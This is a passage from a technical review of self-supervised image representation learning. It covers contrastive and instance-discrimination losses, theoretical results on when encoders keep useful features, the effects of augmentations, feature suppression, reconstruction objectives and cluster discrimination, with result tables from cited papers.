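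L = −ln [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ) / ( exp(zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ) + Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ) ]

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the embeddings of the two views of image i, and the zₖ are embeddings of views of other images, known as negatives. The temperature τ is a positive number, and a lower τ makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity. After training, one discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. MoCo differs mainly in where its negatives come from. It keeps a queue of recent embeddings, so it can use many more negatives than fit in one batch.

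Cao, Yu and Wu (2022), in *Training Vision Transformers with Only 2040 Images*, conclude that contrastive learning is a special case of instance discrimination. They start with the parametric loss and replace the prototype wᵢ with zᵢ′/τ, and the other prototypes with the embeddings of other images divided by τ. This gives the contrastive loss, except that the contrastive loss sums over only the available negatives instead of all N images.

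The reference vectors still change differently. An embedding comes from a single view, whereas a prototype accumulates small changes throughout training. If the classifier gives image k a probability Pₖ, gradient descent moves the prototype wₖ towards the view's embedding z in proportion to 1 − Pₖ when the view comes from image k, and away from z in proportion to Pₖ when it comes from another image. In a large dataset, each image comes up once per epoch and Pₖ is close to zero for views of other images, so most prototypes hardly move at any given step. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. They use label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over all the other images, and they paste part of one image into another and divide the label between the two.

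### DIET and the return of learned prototypes

Balestriero's method, DIET ("Datum IndEx as Target"), uses the parametric loss with little added. It has no projection head or memory bank and doesn't need pairs of views. It relies on strong label smoothing (0.8) because training is often slow without it. The table compares its linear-probe accuracy with that of the contrastive and other self-supervised methods Balestriero lists for the same network.

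| Training data | Network | DIET | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 63.8% | 53.3–65.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 52.0–69.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 71.4% | 52.3–68.5% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-50 | 51.7% | 46.8–54.9% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 of the 1,000 classes) | ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 75.6–83.1% |

The figures for the other methods come from several papers with different settings. SimCLR's reported results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 range from 53.8% to 65.8%, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better. The table does show that learning to recognise individual images is enough to compete on small datasets. Larger networks also did better on CIFAR-100, although they have more capacity to memorise.

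DIET did worse on large datasets. The prototypes for all of ImageNet did not fit in memory, so Balestriero trained on 400,000 of the images and reached 44% to 45% accuracy, compared with 64% to 72% for standard methods. The smaller sample may account for some of that gap.

Success also depended on what the views hid. With only random crops and horizontal flips, a ResNet-34 reached 33% on TinyImageNet, and adding colour changes raised this to 46%.

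### Two cats and two dogs

Suppose the dataset contains two images of cats and two of dogs, and each image is its own class. A model that guesses uniformly gives each class a probability of 1/4, so its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39.

In the first case, the views hide everything that distinguishes the two cats from each other, and likewise the two dogs. Given a view of a cat, the best possible classifier gives each cat a probability of 1/2, so the average loss cannot fall below ln 2, or 0.69. Favouring either cat raises the loss. For example, a classifier that always gave the first cat 80% and the second 20% would have an average loss of 0.92 on cat views. To minimise the loss, the network must therefore give the two cats equal scores on every cat view, and the simplest way to do this is to give them the same prototype. The network learns to tell cats from dogs without any label that groups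 the cats together, because the only differences left in the views are those between cats and dogs.

In this case the loss equals ln 2 plus the loss of an ordinary classifier with two classes, "cat" and "dog". Cao and colleagues note that if the images in each group share a prototype, instance discrimination becomes classification by group. For groups of m images each, the two losses differ only by the constant ln m. In *UNICOM*, An, Deng and colleagues (2023) write the loss for cluster discrimination in the same form, with one prototype per group.

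Now suppose that one cat and one dog wear a red collar, and that the collar is visible in every view. An encoder could output two numbers. The first is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the second is +1 with a collar and −1 without one. If each prototype is s times the embedding of its image, the loss is 2 ln(1 + e^(−2s)), which is 0.25 for s = 1, 0.005 for s = 3, and approaches zero as s grows. The prototypes of the two cats now agree in the first number and differ in the second.

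However, the loss would be exactly the same if we shuffled the four embeddings among the images.

| Encoder | First cat | Second cat | First dog | Second dog | Lowest loss | Cat–dog accuracy of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views hide the collar | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ln 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Views show the collar | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Same embeddings, shuffled | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 3 of 4 |

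In the last row, the cats sit at opposite corners of a square and the dogs at the other two. No straight line separates them, so a linear probe cannot distinguish cats from dogs, even though the encoder identifies every image perfectly. When an identifying detail survives in the views, the loss no longer determines whether the features are useful.

In practice, a detail may be visible in only some views. If the collar were visible in half of them, the lowest possible loss would be half of ln 2, and the encoder in the middle row could reach it by outputting 0 whenever the collar was hidden. The encoder would then lower its loss both by grouping the cats and by telling them apart.

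### A theorem in which prototypes coincide

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved a general version of the first case, for any number of images and classes. They describe each view by a list u of hidden factors, such as position, size or colour, which is a point on a sphere. Their main assumptions are:

- Every image i belongs to one class c(i), and each class has a centre v on the sphere. There are enough classes, spread widely enough, for the differences between their centres to cover all directions.
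- The factors of a view follow a bell-shaped distribution around the centre of the class, with density proportional to exp(κ v·u). A larger κ means views closer to the centre.
- A continuous function turns the factors into an image, and no two lists of factors give the same image.
- The encoder can represent any continuous function, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

At the lowest loss, the classifier's probabilities equal the true probabilities that a view came from each image. Dividing the probability for image i by the probability for image k and taking logarithms gives, for every view,

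(wᵢ − wₖ)·z = κ (v_c(i) − v_c(k))·u

If the two images belong to the same class, they have the same class centre, so the right-hand side is zero for every view. The difference between their prototypes then has a dot product of zero with every embedding. Reizinger and colleagues show that the embeddings cover all directions, so this difference must be zero and the two cat images share a prototype, wᵢ = wₖ.

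The equation also requires the encoder's output z to be a linear function of the hidden factors u, so a linear probe can recover every factor, including those that vary within a class. This is more surprising than the first conclusion, because the image numbers contain no information about position or size.

In simulations with five hidden factors and 100 classes, a linear formula recovered about 99% of the variation in the factors of new examples and almost all of the variation in the class centres. With ten factors, recovery for new examples fell to about 93%. Recovery was also lower, at about 85%, when the views followed a Laplace distribution, which violates the assumptions.

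### Do real views hide which image they came from?

The theorem assumes that the views of an image depend only on its class. Two views of one cat are then no more alike than views of two different cats, and the image number adds no information beyond the class. This assumption rules out the memorising solution because it leaves no individual detail to memorise. The conclusion that prototypes coincide follows almost directly.

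The simulations can't test the assumption, because Reizinger and colleagues generated the views to satisfy it. Their experiments on benchmark images and ImageNet don't test it either, because they used networks trained with class labels instead of image numbers. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not match realistic settings and suggest relaxing it.

We can relax this assumption a little by treating every image as a class with its own centre, which the theorem permits. The same equation then implies that the prototypes of two cats are close if their views have similar distributions, and equal only if the distributions are the same. This explains more plausibly why instance discrimination groups similar images. But the explanation still requires that any view could have come from any image, even if some sources are very unlikely, so it does not apply if, for example,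 a collar always identifies the cat.

In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on one CIFAR-10 class at a time to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images an augmented view came from. If views depended only on the class, no network could be right more than one time in 5,000, or 0.02%. The networks identified the source of new views more than 99.5% of the time, even with the full set of SimCLR augmentations.

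This task is instance discrimination within a single class. Two images with the same prototype would receive the same score, so the network could not tell them apart. The near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that the prototypes did not coincide. They may still have been closer to each other than to the prototypes of trucks, which would be enough for a linear probe. But the theorem doesn't explain why that would happen when an encoder has enough information to identify every image.

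### Equal losses, unequal features

Saunshi and colleagues proved that the problem with the shuffled cats and dogs is general. Suppose there are N images, half in each of two classes, and views of different images never overlap. For any encoder that outputs d numbers, with d much smaller than N, there is another whose contrastive loss is no higher but whose features leave even the best linear classifier close to guessing. Shuffling which image gets which embedding can produce this second encoder without changing the loss, which depends only on how well each image is distinguished from the others. A linear classifier on d numbers can produce only a tiny fraction of the ways to divide N images into two groups, so some shuffle leaves none of its divisions close to the real classes.

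Any guarantee of useful features in this setting must therefore depend on which encoders the network can represent and which of them training tends to find, as well as on the views and the value of the loss.

In their simplest experiment, each example is a list of +1s and −1s, and its class depends on the first few numbers. To create a view, they leave these unchanged and multiply all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. The signs survive, so every view still identifies its source, even though the augmentation looks helpful because it weakens only the irrelevant numbers.

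| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed by hand to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder had the highest loss of the five and almost the best features. It is too simple to combine the irrelevant numbers into an identifier for each example, so it had to use the relevant ones. Weight decay left the two-layer network's loss almost unchanged but raised accuracy by 15 points.

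Saunshi and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-10 with the SimCLR loss. The last two divide an image into patches and learn how to combine information across them, with less built-in preference for local patterns than a convolutional network like ResNet-18. With the full set of augmentations, all three networks showed a similar relationship between loss and accuracy, but the relationship differed between networks when random cropping was left out.

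The architectures differed most when a few scattered pixels were added to each image as an identifying code that remained in every view. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but linear classifiers on their features did little better than guessing. The ResNet's features remained useful. It did not use the code, probably because its small filters make isolated pixels in varying places hard to use.

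Saunshi and colleagues measured both the loss and the accuracy on new images, so this is not ordinary overfitting. The transformer had learned to read the code, a general skill that also worked on images it had never seen. Memorising particular training images is a different failure, and a network could have either one without the other.

The pattern also appeared in text. On news articles in four categories, an encoder that ignores word order reached about 90% accuracy with every kind of view tested. Transformers sometimes achieved a lower contrastive loss but learned worse features.

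Balestriero, however, found that DIET's training loss closely tracked linear-probe accuracy across networks when the label smoothing stayed the same, and recommends using the loss to choose between models without labels. The findings can both be true, because a lower loss may usually come with better features among ordinary networks trained with strong augmentations, much as the three image networks behaved alike under the full SimCLR augmentations. But even with these augmentations, Saunshi and colleagues were able to modify the ResNet and its training so that it reached a low loss with poor features. The training loss is therefore a useful guide within a familiar setup, but relying on it is risky when the network or data is of a new kind.

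### How far can the right architecture compensate?

*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that when a network has limited capacity, contrastive learning recovers the groupings of the data that suit the network's architecture and ignores many others. If the views of each image form their own small cluster, a network that can't easily separate all the clusters will separate the data along the boundaries it can compute. For the two cats and two dogs, it would help if the network could detect ears easily but not collars.

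Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, studied how the architecture and the views interact. Their theory lets views cluster around the individual image instead of its class, which removes the assumption that excluded memorisation. It instead requires that the views of any image can reach every part of the space of hidden factors, even if only rarely. If this "diversity condition" holds and the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, an encoder with the lowest contrastive loss preserves all distances between hidden factors.

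Real augmentations usually leave some factors unchanged. Cropping a photograph of a cat, for example, doesn't change the animal's species. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that in this case some encoders that distort the distances have a lower loss than any that preserve them. Two views of one image always have the same values for the unchanged factors, so an encoder can make the views' representations more similar by giving those factors more weight and shrinking the rest.

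The test of this idea used points on a sphere, which five different functions turned into observations. A general-purpose, fully connected network had to recover the points from the observations. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the original points that a linear formula could recover from the network's output.

| Function | Views vary all factors | One factor fixed | One factor fixed, encoder built to invert the function |
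|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Random network | 1.00 | 0.13 | not available |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Fixing a single factor almost eliminated recovery in most cases, and an encoder with the right structure restored it. The result for the spiral varied widely between runs. Zaliaduonis and colleagues also changed the loss so that an image's negatives shared its fixed factor. This raised R² for the general-purpose network to between 0.60 and 0.65, except for the spiral, where it fell slightly to 0.62. The corrected loss allows other solutions as well as the right one.

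Zaliaduonis and colleagues used SimCLR to train a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, each with about 11 million parameters. The ResNet had the best linear-probe accuracy and the fully connected network the worst under all three sets of augmentations, and the gap widened when training left out cropping. This fits the idea that architecture matters more when the views are less varied. It is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the true hidden factors of photographs. The researchers designed the encoders that worked so well on the sphere with full knowledge of how the data had arisen, an advantage that no image network has.

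## What decides which details an encoder keeps and which it discards?

The people who train an image encoder do not know the factors that produce photographs, so they cannot design the encoder around them, but they do choose how to make the views. Two-view training rewards any feature that has similar values in two views of the same image. Such features may include a cat's ears, its red collar and the colour of the sofa behind it. The training objective treats them all alike, whether or not they matter for later tasks.

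### Keeping the most stable features

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, turn this idea into a formula. They treat the encoder's output as r features, each of which assigns a number to every view. Every feature must have mean 0 and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the others, which prevents the encoder from giving the same output for every image. Training then maximises

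sum over features f of E[ f(view 1) × f(view 2) ]

where both views come from the same image. Under these constraints, each term is the correlation between a feature's values in the two views. Suppose a feature is +1 for warm-coloured images and −1 for cool ones, which are equally common, and random recolouring reverses it in 10% of views. Two views of one image then match 82% of the time, so the correlation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

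The best features come from the two-view operator T, which replaces a feature's value in one view with its expected value in another:

(Tf)(x) = average of f(view 2) when view 1 is x

For some features, called eigenfunctions, T only multiplies the feature by a constant λ, its eigenvalue. λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the feature's stability, because it equals the feature's correlation between views. Luthra and colleagues proved that the best encoder keeps the r most stable eigenfunctions, or mixtures that carry the same information, as long as the r-th is strictly more stable than the next.

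How much this helps with a task depends on how much of the task these features cover. Take a yes/no task with labels +1 and −1, equally common, and let η(x) be the average label of all images that could have produced view x. We can write η as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions with weights β₁, β₂ and so on. The captured posterior energy is

B = β₁² + β₂² + ... + β_r²

If every view determines its label, the squared weights of all the eigenfunctions add up to 1, and B is the share of the task that the encoder keeps. The table gives a made-up example for an encoder with two outputs.

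| Feature | Stability | Task energy (β²) | Stability with stronger colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Colour | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Texture | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At first the encoder keeps outline and colour, so B = 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. With stronger colour changes, it keeps outline and texture instead, and B falls to 0.3. This assumes the colour changes affect only the stability of colour. An encoder with three outputs would have B = 1 in both cases, so what an encoder discards depends on both the views and its number of outputs.

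B also limits the error of a simple classifier that averages the representations of m labelled examples per class and assigns a new example to the nearer average:

error ≤ 1 − B + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB)

With 100 examples per class, the upper limit on the error rate is 21% for B = 0.8. For B = 0.3 it is 73%, which is too high to be useful because random guessing is wrong only half the time.

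Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs labelled with 40 yes/no attributes. They trained two encoders on these faces and used three others already trained on ImageNet. The most recoverable attributes came close to B = 1 with a moderate number of features, but the average over all 40 was lower. With one of the face encoders, the error limit for the male/female attribute was 49% with one labelled example per class and 22% with ten. Earlier limits of this kind were above 50% even with 500 examples.

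They also estimated the most stable features without using labels, and calculated B from those features alone. For the ImageNet encoders, the result was typically within 0.05 of B for the full representation. This supports the link between stability and usefulness among the features each encoder had already learned, but it doesn't show that those were the most stable features in the images. The main tests kept the augmentations fixed for each encoder, so they did not check what happens when colour changes become stronger.

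### Choosing the views

Other experiments did vary the augmentations. In *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on ImageNet with the contrastive method MoCo-v2 and with ordinary class labels. Each row of the table adds one kind of augmentation to those in the rows above.

| Augmentation added | Linear-probe accuracy, MoCo-v2 | Accuracy, trained with labels |
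|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 6.4% | 70.9% |
| Random crops | 53.0% | 77.5% |
| Colour changes | 62.7% | 77.4% |
| Random greyscale | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Blur | 67.5% | 77.3% |

A network can learn from labels which details don't matter. When there are no labels, it has to learn this from different views of the same input. A flipped photograph still shares almost everything with the original, so comparing the two tells the network little about which details to discard.

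Views can also differ too much. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved an upper limit on classification error that depends on two distances between representations. The first is the distance from a view of an image to the closest view of another image in the same class. Stronger augmentation reduces this distance, because a small recoloured crop of one truck can look much like a crop of another. The second is the largest distance between two views of the same image, which stronger augmentation increases.

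In one experiment, SimCLR encoders were trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with different crop sizes and probabilities of colour change. The setting with the smallest sum of the two distances between representations also gave the highest probe accuracy. This result is of limited use for choosing a setting, because the distances can be measured only after training an encoder.

### Content and style

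von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied when an encoder keeps exactly what the views share. They call the hidden factors that never change between views of an image its content, and those that may change its style. A flower's colour is content if the views differ only by cropping, and style if they also differ in colour. The choice of views thus defines the two terms.

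Their main theorem concerns an encoder that makes the representations of two views as similar as possible while spreading the representations of different images as evenly as possible. The encoder then records all of the content, and nothing about style beyond what one could infer from the content. The theorem assumes that:

- a smooth, reversible function turns the factors into an image;
- every combination of factors can occur;
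- every style factor sometimes changes between views, and can move a little in any direction from its current value;
- the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors;
- training has unlimited data and finds the best possible encoder.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, one could recover at least 98% of the variation in content from the representation. One could recover only 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content and changed in every view, but 80% when content influenced style, because content then helps to predict style. A representation with more dimensions than the content needed also encoded style, while one with too few encoded only a mixture of the content factors.

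They then trained SimCLR on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, for which they knew every factor. Guessing the kind of object at random would give 14% accuracy. The other columns show the R² for predicting each factor from the representation.

| How the views differed | Accuracy on kind of object | Object position | Spotlight position | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 42% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
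| Small crops | 14% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour changes | 100% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| New rendering, positions changed | 100% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| New rendering, colours changed | 100% | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

The kind of object is content in every row, but with small crops alone, the encoder recorded the background colour perfectly and nothing about the object. The results matched the theorem better when von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the factors directly and rendered a new image. They suggest that ordinary augmentations fit the theorem's assumptions poorly because they change several factors together and introduce variation absent from the original images.

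### When an easy feature crowds out the others

The background colour and the kind of object were both stable, but the encoder learned only the background. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied this effect, called feature suppression, in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* by adding competing features to images. In one experiment they placed two handwritten digits on a 112 by 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained a network with SimCLR or with labels, then measured how well a linear probe could recognise the small digit on its own.

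| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 97.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 50 pixels | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 88.5% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 39.9% | 20.3% | 99.0% |

An untrained network reached about 16.5% accuracy on the small digit, so at the higher temperature the encoder had learned almost nothing about that digit once the other digit was 60 pixels wide. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout.

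Another experiment gave each image a random code in extra colour channels, which the augmentations did not change. The code resembles the identifying pixels that Saunshi and colleagues added to CIFAR-10. A few bits were enough to ruin the features for recognising handwritten digits. Larger batches, other contrastive losses and MoCo's queue of negatives did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues explain that once the code distinguishes the images in a batch, learning anything else barely reduces the loss. Each extra bit roughly doubles the batch size needed to overcome this.

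The two-view operator suggests why so few bits can do so much damage. If a code is identical in both views, so is any function of it. Eight random bits have 2⁸ − 1 = 255 uncorrelated functions with mean zero, such as the value of the first bit, or whether the first and third bits match. An encoder trained to keep the most stable features could fill 255 outputs with these functions before including any image feature that changes even slightly between views.

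The temperature affects which features an encoder keeps. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions? (2021)* used images that varied in colour, shape and texture. At a high temperature, encoders represented colour well and the other two poorly, while a low temperature reversed this. Encoders also retained the small digit for longer at a low temperature, but still eventually lost it.

*Feature Dropout* (2022) proposes that augmentations help by stopping easy features from suppressing others, as well as by making the encoder insensitive to whatever they change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' results on the computer-generated images fit this idea. When they added colour changes to small crops, the encoder lost the background colour but gained the kind of object and most of its position, even though cropping changes position. But augmentation can only remove easy features that someone has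 thought of. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) instead trains the encoder in stages, so that it learns new features at each stage while keeping the earlier ones.

### Pairing different images of the same kind of object

Two crops of the same photograph of a tow truck usually share some background and the same sticker on the door. These details would rarely match if the two views came from photographs of different tow trucks. Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025) tested such pairs in *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. They spent six months of full-time work matching ImageNet photographs by hand to make 157 pairs in each of 187 classes. For comparison, they also trained on 157 single images from each of these classes, using two augmented views of each image.

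| Training and test on STL-10 | Two views of one image | Two different images |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, all augmentations | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| VICReg, all augmentations | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| SimCLR, random crops only | 24.3% | 64.2% |

VICReg trains without negative examples and keeps its features varied and uncorrelated. The difference was largest when random crops were the only augmentation, where two views of one image share their colours and lighting.

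The comparison matched the number of pairs but not the number of photographs, since a pair of different images can use two photographs while two views of the same image use only one. Alkhalefi and colleagues leave better control of this to future work, but in another of their experiments SimCLR reached 81.7% with 50 pairs per class, or at most 100 photographs, and 79.0% with two views each of 100 photographs. The extra photographs therefore probably don't explain the whole advantage. However, the pairs rely on human knowledge of which objects belong together, and the researchers favoured classes that resemble those in the test datasets. The gains may be smaller with automatic pairing or less familiar objects.

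### Predicting pixels or representations

An encoder can also learn by reconstruction. A second network, the decoder, is trained to reproduce the original image from the encoder's representation of an altered copy. The loss is usually the average squared error over the pixels, so features that account for more pixel variation matter more.

When the encoder and decoder are both linear and the input is unaltered, the encoder that gives the best reconstruction keeps the directions in which the pixels vary most. In photographs, these are mostly broad patches of light and dark. To test how useful these directions are for recognising objects, Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, filtered TinyImageNet to keep only some directions and trained a classifier on the filtered images. It reached 45% accuracy with the highest-variance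 directions, which account for 90% of pixel variance, and 55% with the lowest-variance directions, which account for only 20%.

Deeper autoencoders also learned the high-variance directions first, so a reconstruction can look good long before the encoder has learned the details that distinguish objects. A low reconstruction error does not guarantee good features either. Among networks with the same error, accuracy on ten ImageNet classes ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

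Balestriero and LeCun proved that hiding parts of the image can reduce the problem, though the benefit depends on the shape and size of the hidden parts and on the dataset. They also proved that adding Gaussian noise to the pixels does not help. Images without backgrounds are an exception to the problem, because the directions that matter for reconstruction largely coincide with those that matter for classification, even when the representation has a fifth as many dimensions as the input.

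The alternative is to predict one view's representation from another's, or simply to make the two match, as the two-view methods do. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved both problems exactly for linear encoders. If the features are uncorrelated and the views only add random variation to them, their solutions reduce to two scores. Let c be the variance of a feature across images, and s the variance that the views add to it. The encoder keeps the features with the highest scores:

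matching representations: c / (c + s)

reconstruction: c × c / (c + s)

An encoder trained to match representations between views favours the most stable features. Training it to reconstruct instead favours features with the highest stability multiplied by variance, so it can keep a high-variance irrelevant feature even if that feature changes a lot between views.

Suppose an encoder has one output and can keep either ear shape, which is useful, or background brightness, which is not. Ear shape has variance 1 and stability 0.9, so it scores 0.9 under both methods. The table shows how much variance the views must add to background brightness before the encoder keeps ear shape.

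| Variance of background brightness | Matching representations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 11 | More than 11,011 |
| 0.01 | More than 0.001 | None |

If the background varies a lot, reconstruction needs views that change it a thousand times as much. If it hardly varies, reconstruction ignores it, but matching representations still requires views that disturb it. Van Assel and colleagues proved more generally that reconstruction needs less carefully chosen views than matching does when the irrelevant features are small, and more carefully chosen ones when they are large. More data doesn't make up for badly chosen views under either method, whereas a linear model trained with labels learns to ignore irrelevant features given enough data.

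Their experiments agreed with the theory when images were severely corrupted. DINO and BYOL, which match representations, were then considerably more robust than a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of the image. The theory covers only linear encoders, so it explains these results by analogy.

Reconstruction did better in the experiment with random codes, where Chen and colleagues found that the extra bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a type of reconstruction model. This is probably because eight bits take up only about eight numbers in a representation made for reconstruction. Storing further functions of the same bits wouldn't reduce the reconstruction error, so the rest of the representation can describe the digit.

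### Tasks that need the discarded detail

A detail that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. Luthra and colleagues give the example of an encoder trained on recoloured faces, which might still record whether a person is smiling but not the colour of their hair. In the computer-generated images, training with both crops and colour changes produced an encoder whose output identified the kind of object with perfect accuracy but predicted only 30% of the variation in the object's own colour. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging, where an augmentation chosen for ordinary photographs might remove something that matters for a diagnosis.

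Two-view training can keep details that differ between the views. Zhao and colleagues reconstructed images from the representations of trained encoders. Contrastive encoders preserved the position and size of objects across the whole image, even though random crops vary both, but did not preserve colour accurately. Encoders trained with class labels lost large regions of the image, probably because a few distinctive parts of an object are enough to classify it. A contrastive encoder has to distinguish each image from all the others, so even a detail that is only moderately stable across views can be useful.

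This may help explain how well contrastive encoders transfer to object detection, where a network must find each object and draw a box around it. Zhao and colleagues pre-trained networks on different image collections, then trained all their layers further on the detection dataset PASCAL VOC. The scores in the last two columns run from 0 to 100.

| Images used for pre-training | ImageNet probe, without labels | Detection, without labels | Detection, with labels |
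|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.5% | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| Places (scenes) | 57.1% | 46.7 | 39.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 40.1% | 45.3 | 37.5 |
| Synthia (artificial street scenes) | 13.5% | 37.4 | 40.2 |

Pre-training on unlabelled faces instead of ImageNet lowered the detection score by only three points, although most of the objects in the detection task were not people. Pre-training on artificial images, whose textures and edges differ from those of photographs, lowered it by eleven. Zhao and colleagues conclude that instance discrimination mainly transfers low- and mid-level features rather than knowledge of particular objects. However, they retrained every layer, so the networks could also relearn the high-level features.

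They blame the weaker transfer of label-trained networks on training that pushes them to represent all images of a class alike. But in Alkhalefi and colleagues' experiments, pairing different images of the same kind of object raised SimCLR's detection score on PASCAL VOC from 48.9 to 50.3. Their version of SimCLR brought together only the two images in each pair and pushed apart any other images of the same class in the batch, so the encoder still needed details that distinguish one truck from another.

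## What does grouping similar examples add?

A contrastive encoder that pushes apart two photographs of tow trucks keeps details that can help with later tasks, but makes the photographs' shared category harder to recognise. Cluster discrimination reduces this conflict by giving similar images the same label. An algorithm forms the groups, so the benefit depends on which similarities it finds.

### Negatives from the same class

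Suppose a batch contains 32,768 images drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes. Each image then has, on average, about 33 negatives from its own class. These are only 0.1% of its negatives, but the contrastive loss weights each negative by exp(similarity/τ), where τ is the temperature, so it pushes hardest on the most similar ones. If images of the same class have a similarity of 0.5 and all others 0, at a temperature of 0.1 each same-class negative has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a negative from another class. Together, the 33 same-class negatives account for about 13% of the total push.

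Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared a contrastive loss with a version that uses labels to leave out the same-class negatives. For C equally common classes, they proved that

0 ≤ (loss with same-class negatives) − (loss without them) ≤ ln(1 + e²/(C − 1))

Their loss uses cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, without a temperature, so no negative can have more than e² times the weight of another. The resulting limit is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. At a temperature of 0.1, e² would become e²⁰ and the limit would be too loose to be useful.

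Even so, the two losses produced quite different features. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes trained on 100 labelled examples per class.

| Dataset | Classes | Same-class negatives included | Same-class negatives left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| mini-ImageNet | 100 | 72.9% | 81.3% |

The version without same-class negatives gained 8 to 12 points just by not pushing images of the same class apart, and it never explicitly pulled them together. It needed the true labels to do this, so the table shows how much a perfect grouping could gain rather than how much an automatic one does.

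The proof also holds for any division of the images into C equal groups, even a random one, so it can't explain why contrastive features follow real classes rather than arbitrary groups.

### From single images to clusters

Cluster discrimination has four steps:

1. An encoder turns every training image into an embedding.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
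3. A network learns to predict each image's cluster.
4. One then either embeds and clusters the images again with the improved network, or keeps the first clusters throughout.

The network in step 3 trains with the parametric loss of instance discrimination, but with one prototype per cluster instead of one per image. Identifying one image among 400 million takes about 29 bits. If the images form a million equal clusters, identifying the cluster takes about 20. The other 9 bits distinguish an image from the 399 others in its cluster, and learning them no longer reduces the loss.

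In the example of two cats and two dogs, where one of each wears a red collar, grouping the animals into two clusters would remove the reward for detecting the collar, provided the first encoder places the cats close together. If the encoder responds mainly to collars, the clusters will be "collar" and "no collar", and the next network will learn to ignore the species.

### Preventing collapse

When a network learns from clusters of its own embeddings, it can make the task trivial by giving every image the same embedding. All images then fall into one cluster, and the classifier is always right. In milder cases, most images fall into one cluster.

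*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Online Constrained K-Means* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how successive methods dealt with the risk of one dominant cluster. DeepCluster (2018) alternated between training and ordinary k-means, which does not prevent a dominant cluster. SeLa (2020) required all clusters to be the same size. Both methods needed the embeddings of the whole dataset at once. SwAV (2020) balanced the clusters during training, using only the current batch and stored embeddings from the last few batches.

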